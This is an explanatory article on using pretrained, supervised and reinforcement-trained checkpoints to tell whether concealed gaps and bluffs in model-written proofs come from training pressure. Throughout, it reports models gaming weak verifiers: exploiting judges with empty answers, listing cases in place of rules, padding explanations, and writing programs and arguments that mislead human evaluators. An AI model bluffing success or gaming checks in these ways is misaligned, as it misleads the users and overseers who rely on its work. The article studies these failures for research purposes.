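# Comparing pretrained and reinforcement-trained checkpoints to attribute flaws in model proofs

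## Which training stages are compared, and what flaws do model proofs contain?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which developers set by training the model in stages, each with its own data and measure of success. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Researchers can give several checkpoints of one model the same problem and see after which stage a habit appears.

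When a language model cannot find a mathematical proof it has been asked for, it often writes a flawed one anyway, with lemmas and a closing claim of success, and presents the faulty step as settled. Mathematicians who graded model proofs in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly describe this habit. Comparing checkpoints can help show whether a stage of training, particularly reinforcement learning, produced it.

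### From the base model to the reinforcement-trained model

Such comparisons are possible only when developers publish more than the finished model, and few do. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training for *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Olmo 3 trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and mathematics. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. The objective is to imitate the text, whether or not it is true. The mathematics includes research papers in their original LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, so the model learns the formatting of proofs along with their arguments.

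Mid-training continues the same prediction task on 100 billion selected tokens. About a fifth are synthetic mathematics, and the mix also includes reasoning that other models wrote. A further short stage of training on long documents then produces the base model.

A base model continues text rather than answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then moves on to executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. A base model asked for a proof may also move on to unrelated text, which would make its proofs harder to collect and to compare with those from later checkpoints.

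Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to imitate text, now example answers to prompts. Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, is trained at this stage on synthetic examples that contain such traces. The checkpoint after this stage is the supervised model.

Preference training then trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The Olmo team took both answers from Alibaba's Qwen models and paired them so that the quality of reasoning differed. Lambert describes preference training in general as largely a matter of style, applied to the whole response rather than token by token. Style can make a proof much better or worse, so the checkpoint after this stage is worth testing separately.

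In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a verifier scores them. A verifier is whatever assigns the reward: an answer check, a test suite, a proof checker, a language model or a person. Olmo 3 uses a version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of G answers y₁, …, y_G to the same prompt x, and each answer receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean reward:

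$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j)$$

Suppose two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a false step in a rewarded answer becomes more likely along with the sound steps around it. When all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the Olmo team drops the group. The team also doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that would give extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

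Anyone can download a checkpoint from each training stage. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct variant, which answers without a reasoning trace, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four checkpoints: base, supervised, preference-trained and final. Ettinger and colleagues also released RL-Zero models, which apply reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised or preference training first.

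One limitation of Olmo 3 for studying proofs is that its reinforcement learning rewards only final answers in mathematics. The training also covers coding, instruction following and general chat. A language model scores the chat responses, but the team filtered mathematical prompts out of that data. A change in the model's written proofs after this stage would therefore be a side effect of training on other tasks.

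### What each verifier can miss

A weak verifier accepts some wrong or unjustified work, and each wrong piece it accepts is a false positive. Each kind of verifier is weak in a different way.

Olmo 3's mathematical verifier normalises the final answer, compares it with a reference answer using the algebra program SymPy, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The derivation doesn't affect the score, so a solution with a correct answer but invalid reasoning, called a flawed positive, gets the same score as a valid one. An answer check can also reject good work. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. In one attempt, the Qwen model QwQ correctly found that a property holds for all even numbers, remarked that the task required a boxed answer, and boxed the number 2. Most questions that begin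 "prove that" have no final answer to compare.

A language model used as a grader can take the derivation into account, but it may be generous. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample grading. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 still awarded points for unjustified reasoning, and they inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured answers from OpenAI's models.

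Newer graders do better than those older ones. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini caught around 90 per cent of the wrong steps in a set of model-written competition proofs when they pooled several runs. Pooling also adds false alarms, because an objection in any run counts against a step. On research papers with known errors, the same model found clearly fewer errors as a plain grader than when it first split the proof into self-contained modules and checked them one by one.

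A rubric divides the marks among expected milestones, and either a person or a model can apply it. For the olympiad's first problem, which concerns the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, the judges gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for transforming it into a form that can be bounded, two for the bound and one for completing the proof. Rubrics make grading more consistent, but they also focus graders on the listed items, so an unsupported step between two milestones may lose no marks. To credit a sound proof that takes another route, a grader must be willing to depart from the rubric.

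Formal proof checkers are the strictest. In a language such as Lean, every step has one precise meaning, and a compiler accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules, so it rejects any proof with a logical gap. But the compiler has access only to the formal statement, so it can accept a proof of a statement that doesn't match the original question. Proofs in ordinary prose can have the same problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which tested an AI agent on open problems from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, records two outputs that correctly solved easier versions of the stated problems, and a check of the proof alone would pass both.

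Formal checking also takes a lot of work. Barkallah and colleagues point out that the formal libraries lack much of modern research mathematics, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years. Whoever translates a written proof into Lean may also repair a gap in it, in which case the compiler verifies the repaired proof rather than the one the model wrote.

### Bluffs, overclaimed rigour and hidden gaps

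A bluff is an answer that claims success without a valid argument, when the model could have admitted failure or made an honest attempt. Most of the 264 attempts in the olympiad test earned few points or none, but the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues name two exceptions, both by OpenAI's o3, which conceded that it could not give a rigorous solution to the second problem. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that models also rarely admitted failure in the incorrect proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of graded model proofs.

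Scores have risen a great deal since the olympiad test, in which the best model reached about 30 per cent. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. On seven of them, at least one system produced a proof that expert referees accepted with minor revisions or none. But concealment persisted. The referees repeatedly found proofs that treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing a paper that does not contain the claimed result.

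Overclaimed rigour is wording that presents a heuristic, a checked example or a guess as a proof. One olympiad problem was to prove that every polynomial with a certain property has a nonreal root. Google's Flash-Thinking assumed that all the roots were real, chose the roots 1, 2, …, n, derived a contradiction for that one polynomial, and then claimed the result for every polynomial with the property.

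A hidden gap is a missing or invalid step treated as established. The gap can be very small. In a proof that Barkallah and colleagues examined, an early lemma shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second.

Other gaps occur in steps on which the whole argument depends. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) started from the comments that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published in *First Proof* on an earlier set of ten research questions, then audited eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model. Every proof relied on at least one important claim that it did not justify. One proof presented the false premise that decided the question as "a fundamental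 result in constructive field theory", and the rest followed correctly from it. A search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", followed by a model's judgement, found the gap in only four of the eight proofs, which shows that a proof's wording does not always reveal a gap. Elsewhere the model had applied a real theorem outside its conditions or used a familiar manipulation in a setting where it fails. Eight proofs to three questions are too few to estimate a rate for models in general.

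A proof can have a gap even if it contains no false sentence. On a symplectic geometry question from the *First Proof* set, a model correctly showed how to smooth a surface near each corner but never checked that the local pieces fit together where they overlap.

These categories overlap because they describe different things. A hidden gap is a flaw in a step, overclaimed rigour is a flaw in how the wording presents the support for a claim, and a bluff is a flaw in the whole answer, judged against what the model had to offer. Ordinary errors, such as a wrong sum that any reader can recompute, fall outside all three. On the olympiad's fifth problem, for example, DeepSeek-R1 gave a sum as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016 and drew a wrong conclusion from it.

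### One false claim in three versions

Take the claim that every odd number k greater than 1 divides 2ᵏ − 2. The first cases agree: 2³ − 2 = 6 is a multiple of 3, 2⁵ − 2 = 30 is a multiple of 5, and 2⁷ − 2 = 126 is a multiple of 7. The claim is false all the same, since 2⁹ − 2 = 510 and 9 does not divide 510. (Fermat's little theorem guarantees the divisibility when k is prime, as 3, 5 and 7 are.) A model that has listed the first three cases might continue with any of these sentences:

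- *An admitted gap:* "The claim holds for k = 3, 5 and 7, but I have no argument for general odd k."
- *An honest mistake:* "Expand (1 + 1)ᵏ: every binomial coefficient except the first and last has a factor k in its numerator, so it is a multiple of k, and hence k divides 2ᵏ − 2."
- *A concealed gap:* "The cases k = 3, 5 and 7 establish the pattern, and a standard divisibility argument extends it to every odd k."

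The sentence about binomial coefficients gives a reason, and a reader can find the error in it. For k = 9, the coefficient "9 choose 3" is 84, which is not a multiple of 9 because the denominator cancels part of the 9 in the numerator. The sentence that appeals to a standard argument gives no reasoning to check, and no such argument exists. It overclaims rigour by treating three examples as proof, and it hides the gap between those examples and all odd k.

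If the task instead asked for the remainder when 2¹⁰¹ is divided by 101, both the mistaken proof and the concealing proof would lead to the correct answer, which is 2 because 101 is prime. A check of the final answer alone would give both full reward. A formal checker would reject both as proofs of the general claim, and it would also reject the candid version, which contains no proof.

There are three possible explanations for sentences that conceal a gap in a proof. The model may have made an honest error, attempting an argument that failed and wording it as confidently as a correct one. It may be imitating how proofs sound, since authors of finished mathematics do write "by a standard argument" and usually have one. Or training may have optimised for apparent correctness by rewarding answers that a weak verifier accepted, and the verifier accepted proofs that passed over a gap more often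 than proofs that admitted it.

All three explanations fit the sentence about odd numbers. The model may have misremembered a theorem about primes as one about odd numbers. It may have written "a standard divisibility argument" because textbooks use such phrases at that point in a proof. Or rewards during training may have made that sentence more probable than "I have no argument". More than one explanation could also be true, since the model could learn the phrase by imitation and then use it more often because it was rewarded.

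## Why would a rise after reinforcement learning point to training pressure?

Petrov and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini often called an essential step in an olympiad proof "trivial" without proving it. Nobody can tell from the finished model alone whether this was a genuine mistake, imitation of its training texts or an effect of rewards. Comparing it with a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would help, because that checkpoint learned from the same texts but no verifier had scored its proofs.

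Suppose the supervised model rarely conceals a flaw and the reinforcement-trained model often does. A habit learned by imitation should already be visible by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Honest mistakes should become less common after reinforcement learning, which usually makes a model better at mathematics. But reinforcement learning also adds pressure to satisfy the verifier, which can favour hiding a gap over admitting it. Imitation and honest error could still be made to fit the rise, but neither gives a reason to expect it.

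The comparison uses the concealed-flaw rate, the share of wrong proofs that present a flawed step as established. The rate excludes correct proofs because a model that solves more problems writes fewer wrong proofs, so its total number of concealed flaws could fall even if it concealed flaws in a larger share of those proofs.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Honest error | Imitation of proof style | Training pressure |
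|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Many wrong proofs, some of them confidently worded | Concealment already common, where the model writes proofs at all | Concealment rare, or no more common than in the training text |
| Supervised model | Fewer wrong proofs, similar concealed-flaw rate | Rate close to that of the example answers | Rate still low |
| Reinforcement-trained model | Fewer wrong proofs again, similar rate | Little change | Higher rate after a weak verifier, little or no rise after a strong one |
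| Hard against easy problems | More wrong proofs on hard problems at every checkpoint | Stock phrases on both | The rise falls mostly on hard problems |
| Flaws the verifier catches against flaws it misses | Missed flaws do not increase | Missed flaws do not increase | Missed flaws increase while caught flaws decrease |

A real model may combine all three, so the predictions are tendencies.

The base model is the least informative checkpoint for proofs. It may drift off the problem, so a low rate of concealment is weak evidence of how it would word a full proof. It may also have learned from models that had been through later stages of training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that the developers of Qwen2.5 used instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to filter and write some of the pretraining data. A base model trained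 on such text could imitate a habit that an older model acquired from its rewards. The supervised model is usually the better baseline, although its example answers may also have come from such models.

Comparing easy and hard problems separates the explanations somewhat better. On an easy problem, a sound solution earns the reward, so a bluff gains little. On a hard problem, the bluff may be the only answer in its group that the verifier accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with integer answers, using language models as judges. Some judges accepted empty responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the model learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did this happen only on the easy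 ones. Lyu and colleagues had planted these patterns in the starting models because the original model almost never produced them. Phrases like "by a standard argument" are common in mathematical writing and would not need planting, but they also appear alongside real mathematics, unlike these empty responses.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar increase with difficulty in logic puzzles. The models had to state a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, for example that eastbound trains carry a red car. Some outputs just listed the eastbound trains by name. Across all the models, 40 such lists appeared in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones.

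Models making honest mistakes would also fail more often on harder problems, so a failure rate that rises with difficulty is weak evidence of training pressure by itself. It is stronger evidence if the rise appears or steepens after reinforcement learning. In the puzzle results, GPT-5 and Olmo 3 produced lists while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none, but these are finished models from different families that differ in much more than their reinforcement learning.

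### Flaws the verifier cannot detect

Honest mistakes occur where the mathematics is difficult or the model's knowledge is patchy, regardless of how the answer will be checked. A model that misremembers a theorem will do so whether the verifier examines the derivation or only compares final answers. Lack of ability alone would not explain why mistakes that leave the final answer intact become more common while those that spoil it become rarer. Training with an answer check could explain this shift, because the check rewards the first kind and penalises the second. This is why the last row of the table best distinguishes training pressure from lack of ability.

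Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) could measure such a blind spot exactly in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block a request based on ten features. These programs are simple enough for a computer to work out which features determined each decision. One of the verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing more features than necessary never lowers the score this verifier gives, so it cannot detect padding.

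After 150 training steps, the verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the answer. Word counts stayed unremarkable, so the model had not just become more verbose. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. The result is relevant to proofs because it concerns the reasons given for answers that were nearly always right. But a padded list of features differs from an argument with a missing step, and it hides nothing from a careful reader.

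To apply the test to proofs, a researcher needs a second, stronger check that catches flaws the training verifier misses. Helff and colleagues made one for their puzzles by renaming the trains. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names fails. Written proofs have no equally easy transformation, so the stronger check would usually be an expert or a much better grader, which would also make some errors.

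However, a higher share of flaws in the verifier's blind spot isn't enough to show that training encouraged them, because the share also rises when training removes only the flaws the verifier can catch. In an invented example, a supervised model writes 100 proofs, 20 with flaws that the verifier would catch and 20 with flaws that it would miss. After reinforcement learning, the numbers are 5 and 20. If the missed flaws are also the concealed ones, the concealed-flaw rate has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, though the model conceals no more flaws than before. Evaluators should therefore report the number of concealed flaws per attempt alongside the rate.

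In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied real training runs in which models wrote short Python programs and earned rewards for passing about three tests per task. Many programs that passed were false positives, meaning they failed a separate suite of about a hundred tests per task. The share of false positives was 43.8 percentage points higher on tasks that an audit had marked as weakly tested before training began than on the other tasks. But false positives reached that level within the first training steps and did not increase over 400 steps. Base models wrote the same wrong programs without reinforcement learning. Zhang also audited all 2,821 false positives from one model and confirmed about 48 per cent as wrong, so failing the larger suite is not always the model's fault.

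These programs look like honest but wrong attempts, so they may resemble a mistaken derivation with a correct final answer more than a padded list does. Small models and short tasks limit the comparison.

If the verifier is itself a language model, it could also be especially likely to miss honest errors, because it may have learned the same false version of a theorem as the model it grades. In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang asked two large models to pick out false positives among programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.894 at separating a small model's false positives from sound programs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.617 on its own programs. The two large models did about as badly on each other's programs, so the difficulty seems to come from stronger models' errors being harder to detect, rather than from a model being particularly bad at detecting its own.

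A better test is to change the judge's blind spot and check whether the model's flaws change too. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting models against two related judges. One accepted the lone brace on 63 per cent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 per cent; the other accepted them on 13 and 37 per cent. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more permissive judge in all three runs and the other in one. The permissive judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, 0.979 against 0.933. Shared misconceptions could explain why a model's errors fool one judge, but not why the same starting model becomes more likely to submit an empty answer when trained against the more permissive judge.

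### The causal question as a counterfactual

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a training stage as the difference between the final model's behaviour and the behaviour it would have shown without that stage's updates. Skipping an early stage would change the weights that later stages start from, so the paper estimates the result with a mathematical approximation instead of retraining. The last stage needs no estimate, because skipping it leaves the previous checkpoint. If reinforcement learning comes last, comparing the supervised model with the final one therefore measures the entire stage's effect on that model, including any effect on the flaw.

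But the entire stage includes new problems, longer answers and more practice, as well as a verifier. The claim about training pressure concerns the verifier, and it calls for a different counterfactual: what would this model have written had the same training used a better verifier? Write R for the concealed-flaw rate. The effect of the verifier is R(weak) − R(strong), where both rates belong to models that went through otherwise identical training. The raw rise from the supervised model then has two parts:

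$$R(\text{weak}) - R_{\text{supervised}} = \big[R(\text{weak}) - R(\text{strong})\big] + \big[R(\text{strong}) - R_{\text{supervised}}\big]$$

The second bracket is the change that would also have occurred under a strong verifier. We can attribute the whole before-and-after difference to training pressure only if that bracket is zero.

In an invented example, a supervised model has a concealed-flaw rate of 20 per cent. One copy then trains against a weak verifier, and another gets the same training with a strong verifier.

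| Invented example | Supervised model | After reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Strong verifier | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

Of the 30-point raw rise, five points would have appeared anyway, which leaves (50 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 25 points attributable to the weak verifier. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Since both copies start at 20 per cent, 50 − 25 gives the same answer. If the strong verifier also misses some concealed gaps, training pressure from its weaknesses may have caused part of the five-point rise, and the 25 points then measure only how much worse the weak verifier is than the strong one.

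The method depends on what the comparison group is taken to show. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, use the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and states that did not. The change in coverage in the states without an expansion stands in for what would have happened elsewhere. This requires the parallel-trends assumption: without the treatment, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. In their notation,

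$$\mathbb{E}[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid D=1] = \mathbb{E}[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid D=0]$$

where Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are the untreated outcomes before and after, D = 1 marks the treated group and D = 0 the comparison group. Here the treatment is the use of the weak verifier in place of the strong one. The assumption is that the copy trained on the weak verifier would also have risen by five points if it had trained on the strong one.

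This assumption is plausible when the two models are copies of one checkpoint with otherwise identical training, but it is much harder to defend when the comparison model is borrowed. Suppose a researcher has no strong-verifier copy and uses another laboratory's model, whose rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, while the first model's rose from 20 to 50. The borrowed model's rate rose by five points, which is also a rise by half. If the first model would have gained five points, its expected rate is 25 per cent and the verifier's effect is 25 points. If it would have risen by half, its expected rate is 30 per cent and the effect is 20 points. The researcher cannot tell from the four observed rates which is right. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes a weaker version of the assumption, in which trends need to be parallel only among cases that are alike in observed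 respects. For proofs, that could mean comparing problems of equal difficulty, though this would not correct for differences that nobody recorded.

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) applied the method to checkpoints from a single training run. To estimate how well a language model would have predicted a passage if it had never trained on it, they compared the change in its predictions on trained passages with the change on held-out ones. They also assumed no anticipation, meaning that training has no effect before it happens. A pipeline for proofs can violate this assumption. If a model already trained on the weak verifier wrote the supervised examples, some of the verifier's influence is in the 20 per cent baseline, and the before-and-after rise understates that influence.

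This design cannot be copied within one run by using caught flaws as the comparison group for missed flaws, because the verifier penalises caught flaws and so training affects them too. If caught flaws fell from 20 to 5 per 100 proofs while missed flaws stayed at 20, subtracting the change in caught flaws from the change in missed flaws would give a rise of 15, even though missed flaws had not risen.

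Chance also affects the comparison, and grading more proofs from the same two models doesn't remove it, because each model comes from a single training run. The two runs that Arunkumar and colleagues trained on the exact score ended at 0.838 and 0.905. That difference is about as large as the fall from 0.731 to 0.667 under the verifier that missed padding, although the gap between the two kinds of training was about three times as large. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* traces changes through the base, supervised, preference-trained and final checkpoints of OLMo 2, and cautions that its evidence comes from only one training lineage. Such a series can show at which stage a change appeared, but attributing the change to the verifier requires runs in which only the verifier differs.

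### When the flaw was already common

If the base or supervised model already conceals most of its flaws, the habit didn't originate in reinforcement learning. Imitation, possibly of an older model's text, is then the more natural explanation. A further rise during reinforcement learning could still come from training pressure, since training may select an existing habit without creating a new one. In the scheme that Lyu and colleagues tested, the chance that a pattern will be exploited first depends on how often the starting model produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A weak verifier has more opportunities to reward a concealing phrase if the model already uses it often.

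A flat rate doesn't rule out an effect of the verifier either. In the invented example, the supervised model could instead begin at 50 per cent, stay there after training on the weak verifier, and fall to 25 after training on the strong one. The raw change under the weak verifier would be zero, but the effect of the verifier would still be 25 points, because the weak one left in place a habit that better checking would have reduced. For the same reason, Zhang's flat series of false positives had to be compared with a second group of models, trained on the stronger tests. On held-out tasks those models finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead on average, so in that setting the weak tests did little measurable damage to overall performance. Pass rates do not measure candour, however, and a proof-writing model could have the same success rate under both verifiers while wording its failures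 differently.

A low rate in the base model also doesn't rule out pretraining as a source. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of that bias, the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and the T5 base model −0.03, both close to zero. After each model's original fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. Comparing only these checkpoints would suggest that the fine-tuning data caused the difference. Itzhak and colleagues then trained each base model on the other's fine-tuning data, using several random seeds. Across all 32 biases, models that shared a pretrained base resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data.

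Their study did not include reinforcement learning or proofs, but it makes it harder to attribute a behaviour to a single cause. A base model can have a tendency that appears only after later training. Removing either stage may then eliminate the behaviour, so both are causes in the counterfactual sense, and their shares need not add up to 100 per cent. For example, training pressure could explain 25 points even if pretraining supplied every phrase that the model uses to hide a gap.

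### A training cause is not an intention

Saying that a model intends to deceive implies that it has some grasp of the gap in its proof and words the proof so that the reader won't notice. Reinforcement learning can produce the same wording when neither is true. If a rewarded proof contains the phrase "a standard argument", GRPO makes that phrase more likely, whether or not anything inside the model represents the fact that no such argument exists.

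*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces much of one harmful habit in OLMo 2 to bad labels in its preference data. The supervised checkpoint refused nearly all the harmful requests the researchers tried. After preference training, the model still refused the plain requests, but it complied with about 7 per cent of those that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The training data included pairs that marked the harmful answer as the better one. Removing the examples ranked as most responsible and repeating the training reduced the habit by 63 per cent, while reversing the preference in those examples reduced it by 78 per cent. This explanation does not require the model to have had a plan. Preference training differs from reinforcement learning with a verifier, but mislabelled pairs and a verifier's false positives both reward the wrong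 answer.

Some outputs look more deliberate. In the train puzzles, GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of cases in the form of a general rule, and Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. But the puzzle's weak check also accepts an undisguised list, so it gives no extra reward for the disguise. GPT-5 could have used that form simply because the instructions asked for a rule.

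Evidence from inside the model is also hard to interpret. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that paired names with tasks and asked which task belonged to a given name. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, recovered the right task in 73 per cent of the trials that one model got wrong. They use a small example to show that a probe can do this even when the model isn't withholding the answer. Suppose the correct answer is 0 or 1, and a model always scores option 0 at 0, but scores option 1 at −2 when the answer is 0 and at −1 when the answer is 1. The model chooses option 0 every time because its scoring is badly calibrated, yet a probe could read the correct answer from the score of option 1 without error. Similarly, a probe that detected a false lemma in a model's internal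 activity would show that information about the falsehood was present, but not whether it affected the model's description of the lemma as standard.

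## How is bluffing measured separately from being wrong?

A reader can identify a concealed flaw in a proof by judging whether a step is invalid and whether the text presents that step as established. Neither judgement requires knowing what the model represented internally. Evaluators who record only whether each proof is wrong cannot distinguish a model that bluffs more from one that is worse at mathematics.

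### Two percentages from the same proofs

In an invented example, a supervised model and the reinforcement-trained model built from it attempt the same 100 proofs. An expert finds every flaw and records how the text presents it.

| Invented example | Supervised model | Reinforcement-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proofs | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong proofs that conceal the flaw | 16 | 14 |
| Concealed flaws as a share of all proofs | 16% | 14% |
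| Concealed flaws as a share of wrong proofs | 20% | 35% |

A count of bad proofs shows only the fall from 80 to 40, which looks like pure improvement. For a user, the relevant figure is the share of requests that produce a proof with a concealed flaw, which falls from 16 to 14 per cent. The concealed-flaw rate measures how often the model hides the failure when it fails, and it rises from 20 to 35 per cent. The explanation from training pressure predicts a change in this rate.

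The number of concealed flaws per proof equals the share of proofs that are wrong times the concealed-flaw rate. This gives 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 before reinforcement learning and 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 after it. The number falls slightly even though the concealed-flaw rate rises, because the share of wrong proofs halves.

Someone deciding whether to trust a finished proof needs another figure, the share of sound-looking proofs that are wrong. Suppose a reader catches every flaw except the concealed ones. Of the supervised model's proofs, 36 would look sound to this reader (20 correct and 16 with concealed flaws), and 44 per cent of those would be wrong. Of the reinforcement-trained model's proofs, 74 would look sound and 14 of those, or 19 per cent, would be wrong. So a proof that looks sound can become more trustworthy even as the concealed-flaw rate rises.

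The rate also uses only the wrong proofs, so the sample is smaller than 100. A rough 95 per cent interval for the 15-point rise runs from −2 to 32 points, and this does not account for the 40 remaining failures probably being on harder problems.

### Human evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model usually learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model is then trained to raise the predicted rating.

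One task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the choices to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights had to pick one and argue for it. In the other task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. Both models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison was between a supervised model and a reinforcement-trained one.

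The reading task used two versions of the reward, one from a task-specific model trained to predict human ratings of answers and arguments, and the other from a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two responses. In the programming task, a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. This rule substituted for human checking, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

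In the main experiment, 35 evaluators hired through the freelance site Upwork judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know which model had written an output, never saw the same question twice and earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues counted an output as approved if the evaluator was more than 50 per cent confident in it.

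| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluation error, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the outputs were barely more correct. Evaluation error counts every wrong verdict, including the rejection of good work. Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent, so the reading evaluators were already not far from guessing at the start. The false positive rate counts only wrong outputs that an evaluator approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't change just because one model fails on different questions.

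The rise is not explained by evaluators making less effort. They used the full three minutes on both models' reading answers and spent slightly longer on the later model's programs, 558 seconds against 540. The later model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. One of them passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the APPS tests.

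Wen and colleagues then trained the same starting models with an accurate reward, given for the correct answer in the reading task and for passing all the APPS tests in programming. On 160 of the 250 questions, correctness improved and false positives rose much less than under the original rewards. In programming, comparing the two rewards is close to comparing a weak verifier with a strong one. The reading comparison is less direct because the accurate reward did not depend on the argument. Evaluators generally found the resulting arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which did not count as approval.

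These false positives measure how convincing a wrong output is. That is broader than concealment, because a reader with three minutes can also miss an honest mistake.

### What later work has changed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected and reran the code and found serious problems in the reading task. The reward models never received the passage, so they could not check an argument against it. The code also shortened the passage for the language model so much that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right even though it has little opportunity to answer correctly.

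They repeated the training with the general reward, longer passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. In another run, they kept the newer model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the language model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not rerun the task-specific version or repeat the human evaluation.

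The programming result has held up better. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. In the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In a reply on the same page, the original study's team defends the missing passage as a simulation of evaluators who have no time to check a long source.

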